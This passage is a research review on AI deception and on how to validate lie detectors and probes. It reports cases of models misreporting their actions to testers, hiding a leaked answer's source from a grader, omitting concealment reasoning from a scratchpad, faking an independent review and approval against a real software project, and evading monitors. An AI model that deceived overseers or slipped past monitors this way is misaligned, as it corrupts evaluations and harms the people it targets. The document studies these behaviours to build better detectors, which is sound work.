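A model can also mislead the people it works for. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it misinformed testers about what it had not done.

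OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations. Without the tests or a rate, outsiders can't tell how many of the inaccurate reports were deceptive and how many were careless summaries of a long task.

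Two more cases involve early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested before releasing a later version to selected organisations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's account of its tests, describes a model that searched a database too broadly and saw answers it was not supposed to see. It submitted one of them, but widened the uncertainty range so that the answer would not look suspiciously precise. Researchers found patterns in its activations that they associate with avoiding suspicion and with strategic manipulation.

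*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a single training episode in which a model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the grader. The model left this out of its scratchpad, the space where it wrote down its reasoning.

| Case | What was false or hidden | Intended audience | Evidence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
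| Mythos 5, denial and fake reviewer | That the code was harmless and someone independent had checked it | People involved in a real software project | Posts, code and a summary of the model's reasoning | One of 43 runs |
| Mythos 5, fake approval | That the project had approved the change | Other AI agents | The message and the project's records | The same run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | What the model had and had not done | Testers | OpenAI's internal tests | "Some tests", with no rate in press reports |
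| Early Mythos Preview, leaked answer | Where the answer came from | Whoever graded it | The database query, the answer and activations | One incident |
| Early Mythos Preview, incomplete scratchpad | Its reasoning about avoiding detection | The grader | Reasoning that did not appear in the scratchpad | One training episode |

Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents occurred in earlier versions of Mythos Preview and that the final version is much better, although reckless and deceptive behaviour does not seem to have disappeared completely.

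Cases of uninstructed deception are harder to use for testing a probe when their labels are based on evidence from activations. The probe also reads activations, so it might agree with a label because both rely on the same misleading pattern. Posts and file records provide a more independent check.

### Error, permission and the pursuit of a score

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it represented them as fictional, its behaviour would resemble lying to a computer-controlled guard in a video game. The false review would still be an attempt to deceive, but the harm to real people would come from a mistake.

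Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When the full record of a model's work gets too long, the model writes a summary of it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the outside world's responses, or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

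With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

Correcting the mistake about who was real did not stop the attack, so that mistake doesn't seem to explain it fully. Mythos 5 may still have doubted the additions, and rightly, because the researchers were simulating everything. Even so, an explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than information about harm did, which fits the idea that the model was pursuing a task whose limits were unclear.

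The original task left room for this behavior because UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the agents could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

UK AISI says that the agent was never instructed to deceive. It is harder to say whether the deception was unsanctioned, because trickery is a normal part of hacking and nobody had ruled it out. The experimenter similarly gave Feeley and deTurck's unsanctioned liars no instructions about what to tell the interviewer, but those students knew the interviewer was a real person.

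The leaked answer shows how deception can accompany gaming a score. The model cheated by submitting the value it had seen, and this would have been cheating even if it had disclosed the source. It also deceived by widening the uncertainty range, which hid the source. Anthropic is fairly confident that the early model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. Levine's trivia players were also pursuing a reward that someone else, the experimenter, had offered, and they still lied when they denied taking a shortcut to it.

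GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports are the hardest to classify. Training that rewarded convincing reports could have produced them without any intent to deceive, so showing deception would require evidence such as a written plan to omit an action.

### Reasoning that supports the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. The model often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent. But human programmers also keep such files when they use AI assistants, so the file doesn't help distinguish a human maintainer from an AI one.

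The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most often, and all the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers therefore suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion allows it to continue the task.

This complicates MASK's assumption that a model's answers reflect its beliefs when it isn't under pressure. By that standard, Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was real in many of the edited versions, and contradicted this belief when it called him simulated in its reasoning. But that reasoning wasn't meant to deceive anyone, so it would be a stretch to call it a lie. The model may represent the situation differently while working on a task.

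Other models' answers also conflicted with their actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of this conflict in just three models.

Motivated reasoning could also make some honesty measures ineffective. A monitor that checks for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its actions will find none if the model has already declared in its reasoning that the target is fictional. Anthropic concluded after a separate incident that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

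### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A rate measured at the start of training may therefore be far below the finished model's rate.

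A model that believes the people around it are simulated may deceive them more freely, while one that recognises a test of its honesty or safety may behave better than usual. Experiments on people have equivalents of both effects.

| What the model recognises | Human equivalent | Likely error when researchers apply the result to real use |
|---|---|---|
| That the people or services are simulated | A mock-crime participant who knows that the lie is part of a study | They expect too much deception |
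| That the test measures honesty or safety | A trivia player who guesses that the experimenter wants to see who cheats | They expect too little deception |

Greene and Paxton tried to prevent the second problem by telling participants that their coin-flip study was about predicting the future. AI researchers also have to disguise their tests, but if they ask a model what it suspected, they can't assume its answer is true.

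Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured both kinds of recognition. They also counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-6.1 Astra, in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%.

Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a safety test in only 2% of samples. But when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly a safety test. The question may have prompted some of these answers, so the true rate of recognition during the task could be anywhere between the two figures, or outside that range if the written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect what the model recognized.

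Anthropic's later models did much better on the exercise. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, they also recognised the safety test much more often, which could by itself explain the improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test and never attacks where it does. If recognition rose from 2% to 90%, the attack rate would fall from about 59% to 6%, although the model would be just as dangerous in situations it believed were real.

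GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of samples, and the other models in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they may be weak evidence of what it would do to people it took to be real.

A model can also mistake real systems or people for parts of a simulation or test. Anthropic describes separate incidents in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. In UK AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 was taking part in a test, but the maintainers were not. A student in a mock crime would make a similar mistake if he lied to a passing stranger because he thought she was one of the experimenter's actors.

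Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They point out that some models also mention simulations in ordinary use. Excluding every run with such a mention could therefore remove some of the behaviour that matters outside the laboratory.

### Apes, anecdotes and controls

A year before the incident, another group at UK AISI had argued that research of this kind was too weak to support its conclusions. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised claims that models are "scheming", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

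Attempts to teach apes language also began with striking anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

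Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in a famous story about GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that blocks automated programs, and told the worker that it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much else the researcher suggested.

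Summerfield and colleagues want better controls in studies of AI deception. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and compared it with one told to answer correctly. The first gave more wrong answers, but this could just show that models follow instructions. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although a model might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues still accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in that study, because it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

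Summerfield and colleagues also object to the word "spontaneous". In a 2024 experiment by Järviniemi and Evan Hubinger, a model playing a company's assistant wrote favourable comments about the company on request. When auditors asked about unethical requests, it did not mention this one. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may not have classed the request as unethical. This objection applies less to Mythos 5's fake review, because that case involved a false statement and a plan to make it look independent.

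The GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview cases remain anecdotes by this standard, because nobody outside the companies can compare their frequency with a baseline. The Mythos 5 case started as an anecdote too, but researchers have since added the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Järviniemi's team varied what the model knew and tested other models in the same situations. Anthropic restarted the original run from a chosen point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

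The replays make it unlikely that the attack was a random slip. They don't show how often Mythos 5 would attack in general, because they all start from one transcript in which the model had already tried other approaches and failed. More replays wouldn't solve this, just as adding judges to a lie-detection study can't make up for having only one sender.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies to their criticism, including that one example is enough for someone worried about worst cases. They answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The call could be cheating or a mistake, and they argue that only a pattern of bad calls can settle which. That is right about a brief anecdote, but a detailed record of a single incident can sometimes settle it too. If the player had told a friend beforehand that he would call the next close serve out, one call would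 be enough to show that he cheated, though not how often he does. The summary of Mythos 5's reasoning about the timing of its fake review is evidence of this kind.

They are also cautious about the reply that a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, because that text may only partly reflect how the model produces its answers. In the Mythos 5 case, the written reasoning at least matches what the agent then did. In the early Mythos Preview case, the scratchpad left out the reasoning that mattered. This supports their caution, but it also means that reading scratchpads can make deception look rarer than it is.

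Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ability to scheme creates some risk whether or not a model tends to use it. But they think this risk is much less serious than a tendency to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. The three attacks that followed "DO NOT ATTACK" suggest that Mythos 5 was not fully compliant. However, the prohibition was in a summary that also contained contradictory statements. Developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request, where a model might follow it more reliably.

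## Validating an honesty measure beyond instructed lies

Developers and testers have so far reported too few cases of uninstructed deception to test a detector on. Instructed lies are plentiful, but a detector that catches them may miss uninstructed ones. A validation study therefore has to produce both kinds of lie in the same situations and test the detector on each.

Research on people suggests four requirements for such a study:

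- Vary the instruction and the incentive separately, unlike permission and stakes in Hartwig and Bond's samples.
- Check what the model believes without relying on the detector. Wrong labels are as much a danger here as false confessions are in studies of suspects.
- Include truthful answers given under the same pressure as the lies, as Davis and colleagues did with suspects' admissions.
- Report each kind of lie separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them.

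### A design with eight cells

Suppose a model answers tenants' questions for a letting agency. The model's prompt includes a safety record, and a tenant asks whether the boiler passed its last inspection. The researcher varies three parts of the prompt. The record shows either a pass or a failure. In one sentence, the researcher either instructs the model to tell tenants that the boiler passed or gives the agency's opening hours. In another, the researcher states either that the agency will lose its contract if tenants complain or that complaints have no consequences.

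This gives eight versions of the prompt. Each row of the table covers two of them, one for each record.

| Instruction | Incentive | Record shows a failure, answer is "it passed" | Record shows a failure, answer is "it failed" | Record shows a pass, answer is "it passed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rare, and probably a mistake | Ordinary truth | Ordinary truth |
| Yes | No | Instructed lie | Truth that disobeys | Truth that obeys |
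| No | Yes | Uninstructed lie | Truth told despite the incentive | Truth that suits the agency |
| Yes | Yes | Instructed lie with an incentive | Truth told despite both | Truth that suits both |

The instruction is worded the same whatever the record shows, so obeying it produces a lie in some versions and a truth in others. A probe that detects only the instruction would flag both the lies and the truths.

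The researcher can then compare lies with truths in two ways. A same-prompt comparison looks at two answers to the same prompt, in which the inspection failed, and compares "it passed" with "it failed." A same-words comparison keeps the instruction and incentive the same and compares "it passed" after a failed inspection with "it passed" after a successful one.

A detector has to do well on both comparisons. One that reacts only to bad inspection records will do well on the same-words comparison, because only the lies follow such records, and one that reacts only to the words "it passed" will do well on the same-prompt comparison. A program that checks the answer against the record would do well on both without measuring the model's beliefs, so the study also needs questions whose answers the model learned in training and the prompt does not contain.

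The researcher measures the effect of the instruction by comparing the detector's results on instructed and uninstructed lies told with the same incentive, and the effect of the incentive by comparing instructed lies told with and without it. The truths told under pressure show how many false alarms to expect from a threshold set on ordinary answers. There will be too many false alarms if pressure raises the scores of both lies and truths, as context overshadowing predicts.

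Self-selection can still distort these comparisons. Without an instruction to lie, a model might lie about boilers but never about asbestos. If the instructed lies cover both topics, a difference between the instructed and uninstructed lies could come from the topic. The researcher should therefore compare lies from scenarios that produce both instructed and uninstructed lies.

### Checking belief and filling the cells

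The existing study closest to this design is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a model plays a customer-service agent for a company that would profit from denying customers something they are owed. Before each conversation, the same model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score the conversation for deception only if this answer is correct.

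The benchmark has 112 cases. In 64, the company owes the customer what they ask for, and in the other 48 a refusal is correct, which provides truthful denials to compare with the false ones. Another model judges whether the agent lied and, if so, must quote the false sentence. A program then checks that the quotation appears in the conversation.

The neutral question shows only what the agent knows about the customer's entitlement. If the agent also invents a cancellation fee, the researchers can't tell from this check whether it knew the fee was false. They use conversations without a conflicting incentive to estimate how common such errors are.

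KnownLieBench has three prompt conditions (honest, incentive and instructed) instead of the four in the table. Its instructed prompts also include a role and examples, so it cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. It measures how often models lie and does not test probes.

A neutral question also can't rule out that the pressured prompt changed the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues describe three sources of further evidence: what the model does, what its activations contain and how it acquired the belief. In the boiler example, the researcher could let the model book repairs after it answers the tenant. If it says the boiler passed and then books an engineer to fix the fault listed in the record, its action contradicts its statement. Activations are a poor source of labels for testing a probe, because the probe also takes them as input.

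Some cells may be hard to fill because some models rarely lie. If the lies are independent, about 100 are enough to estimate a detector's catch rate to within ten percentage points. The 18 models in KnownLieBench lied in about a quarter of conversations where they had an incentive to lie but no instruction to, so a typical model would need about 400 such conversations to produce 100 lies. Claude Sonnet 5 lied in 1.6% of them, so it would need more than 6,000. GPT-5.5 told no lies, even when instructed to.

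Running the same few scenarios thousands of times would produce enough lies but not enough variety. For the most honest models, researchers may have to validate a detector on another model's lies and assume the result applies to the honest model too.

### How a pooled score hides a failure

Suppose that 90% of the lies in a test set are instructed and that a detector separates them from truths with an AUC of 0.98. The other 10% are uninstructed, and its AUC on them is 0.55. If the researchers compare both kinds of lie with the same truths, the pooled AUC is a weighted average, because a lie drawn at random is instructed nine times out of ten:

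0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.937

Someone who sees only the 0.937 would think the detector works well, although it is barely better than chance on uninstructed lies. The pooled score also changes with the mix of lies.

| Share of lies that are uninstructed | Pooled AUC if uninstructed lies score 0.55 | Pooled AUC if they score 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.937 | 0.977 |
| 50% | 0.765 | 0.965 |
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.950 |

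In the top row, a detector that fails on uninstructed lies scores only 0.04 lower than one that catches most of them. A developer could make up half of that difference by adding instructed lies until they were 95% of the set, which would raise the failing detector's score to about 0.96.

These proportions are realistic: fewer than one in ten of the lies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test data were uninstructed.

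### What it means when a detector flags nothing

A developer may also want to use a detector to show that a model rarely lies. Suppose the detector never gives false alarms and flags none of 300 answers. How often the model could still be lying depends on the share of lies the detector catches.

If a model lies at rate p and the detector catches a share s of its lies, each answer has a probability of sp of being a lie that the detector flags. If the answers are independent, the probability of no flags in 300 answers is (1 − sp)³⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 5% gives sp = 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the lie rate is p = 0.0099/s.

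| Share of lies the detector catches | 95% upper bound on the lie rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 9% | 11% |
| 2% | 50% |

A developer who validated the detector on instructed lies might believe that it catches 95% of lies and conclude that at most about 1% of the 300 unflagged answers are lies. If the detector catches only 9% of uninstructed lies, the true rate could be as high as 11%, or about 33 lies. The developer would need about 3,300 answers with no flags to lower that bound to 1%.

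The 9% and 2% in the table are the shares of uninstructed lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe flagged in their smaller and larger models. These are also estimates. The 9% comes from about 24 flagged lies out of 271, which is compatible with a true share as low as 6%. That share would raise the upper bound from 11% to about 17%.

Real detectors give false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 300 honest answers would produce about three flags, and someone would have to investigate each one before the developer could claim there were no lies.

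### The case for instructed lies

Instructed lies are useful as a test set because researchers know what they asked for, so labelling takes less judgement than when a model might have misled someone slightly or made a mistake. Researchers can also ask the same question twice, once with an instruction to lie and once with an instruction to be honest.

Uninstructed lies also take more conversations to collect. An instruction raised the average lie rate in KnownLieBench from about 25% to 69%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 1.6% to about 37%, so the same number of conversations with it would provide over twenty times as many instructed lies as uninstructed ones.

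*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used a measure of deception called belief misalignment to compare default prompts with prompts for deception or truthfulness. In conversations about housing and nutrition, prompts for deception slightly lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's measured deception, and prompts for truthfulness raised it in some other models. Labels based on the prompt alone would therefore be unreliable in such conversations and need checking.

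Cooney and colleagues regard their set of instructed lies mainly as a tool for comparing and improving detectors, but it can mislead even for that purpose. A developer choosing between the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes by balanced accuracy on instructed lies would have picked the Apollo probe, which did worse on the trained liars.

### Whether passing on instructed lies is a necessary first step

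A more modest claim is that instructed lies make a good qualifying test, because a detector that can't catch easy lies won't catch hard ones. Luikham's results support this, since the probe trained on uninstructed lies was nearly perfect on instructed ones. In that model, a good detector of uninstructed lies would also have passed a test on instructed ones.

Whether this holds in general depends on what the detector is supposed to measure. If it should flag any statement that contradicts what the model represents as true, an instructed lie is a fair test, and missing it counts against the detector. If it should flag only an intention to mislead someone, a detector could miss an instructed lie and still be working correctly. Smith and colleagues point out that a model instructed to deceive may just be playing a part, and that a detector that works perfectly on strategic deception might not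 respond to simpler kinds.

A detector can also fail a test on instructed lies mainly because of the model that produced them. The judge that reads a model's written reasoning barely beat chance on instructed lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. A developer who used that result to screen detectors would have rejected the one that later did best on the trained liars. But the judge had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95 on instructed lies from the two models that Cooney and colleagues used to make those liars, so it would have passed if the developer had tested it on those models.

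Failing a test on instructed lies is therefore a reason to investigate a detector, and often to reject it. Passing is much weaker evidence, because detectors that fail on other lies often pass too. As an invented example, if half of all candidate detectors work on uninstructed lies, and 95% of those that work pass the instructed test along with 80% of those that don't, then a detector that passes has a 54% chance of working, only slightly above the original 50%. One that fails has a 20% chance. In actual tests, all three detectors that Cooney and colleagues retrained for each model did well on instructed lies and much worse on models trained to lie.

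Developers also do not have to run the tests in that order. If they have even a small set of well-labelled uninstructed lies, they can test every detector on it, including those that failed on instructed lies.

### What researchers can do with models but not with people

Researchers can return a model to the same point in a conversation as often as they like. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses this to find when a model becomes committed to deceiving. The researchers keep the model's written reasoning up to a given sentence, sample many continuations, and repeat this for each sentence. In all five settings they use, incentives rather than instructions lead to deception, and the researchers label it using fixed rules.

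This method could help validate a detector. Suppose 10% of continuations that start after the fourth sentence end in a lie, but 90% of those that start after the fifth do. A detector that responds to the coming lie should give a much higher score after the fifth sentence than after the fourth. If its score is already high after the first sentence, it may be responding to the scenario instead.

Researchers can also remove an instruction and keep everything else the same. Feeley and deTurck had to compare different students with and without permission to lie, because a student who has heard the experimenter's request will remember it. A model starts each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can test the same model with and without the instruction. They should replace the instruction with a neutral sentence of similar length, since deleting it would also shorten the prompt.

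Finally, researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. Luikham took a small number of scenarios in which the model had invented something without being told to, then subtracted a direction associated with invention from the model's activations. Subtracting a direction derived from instructed lies made 97% of the answers honest by the judge's rating, and subtracting one derived from uninstructed lies made 86% honest. But random directions also made 35% of the answers honest on average, so any such experiment needs a random control.

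A direction that changes how often a model lies may still be a poor detector of lies, so researchers have to test detection and control separately. Luikham's most effective directions for control came from activations at the end of the prompt, yet a probe trained and tested there on uninstructed lies did barely better than chance.

### Motive, retraining and adversarial tests

Researchers have no settled account of what, if anything, a model wants, so they can't assume that the incentive in the boiler example creates stakes like a suspect's. This uncertainty also affects which answers a detector should flag. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured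 countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to mislead the monitor, or acquired a habit of harsh wording without representing the reason for it. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. Until researchers can tell the difference, they should report such cases separately from lies that contradict a belief they have checked the model holds.

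Further training can make a validation result out of date. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked for this by fitting new probes to the activations of models they had trained using their detector. The new probes gave the same rates of undetected deception as the original ones, within error. But the researchers had deliberately limited how far training could move the models from their starting point. Developers who train a model more heavily would need to repeat the validation.

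Changing the source of the answers can also matter. The same team fitted a probe to answers written by people and other models, then used it on an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At its most sensitive settings, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones. The truthful answers in a validation study should therefore come from the model that the detector will monitor.

Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI propose a contest between two teams. A red team builds models that lie, and a blue team tries to identify the lies without too many false alarms. The red team can also train its models to evade the blue team's detectors, which makes the contest a harder test of the detectors than a fixed set of lies.

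The contest would provide evidence for claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the developer's control". Such claims depend on the share of lies the detector missed in the contest, and on the assumption that it would miss no greater share in real use. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to make this argument with high confidence yet. The red team can still use only lies that some method can already detect, and it will have far less computing power than the companies that train the most advanced models. A model that recognises the test might also lie clumsily during it and more subtly afterwards. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this problem for lie detectors.

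Developers need much less evidence for a detector if they use it only to decide which conversations to examine more closely. It could be useful for this even if it detects misbehaviour in general instead of lying. Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, similarly suggest choosing specific behaviours that developers want to catch in current models. One might be a coding model's false report that it has repaired a program. Researchers can label this behaviour from the altered test file without first deciding whether the model intended to deceive anyone.
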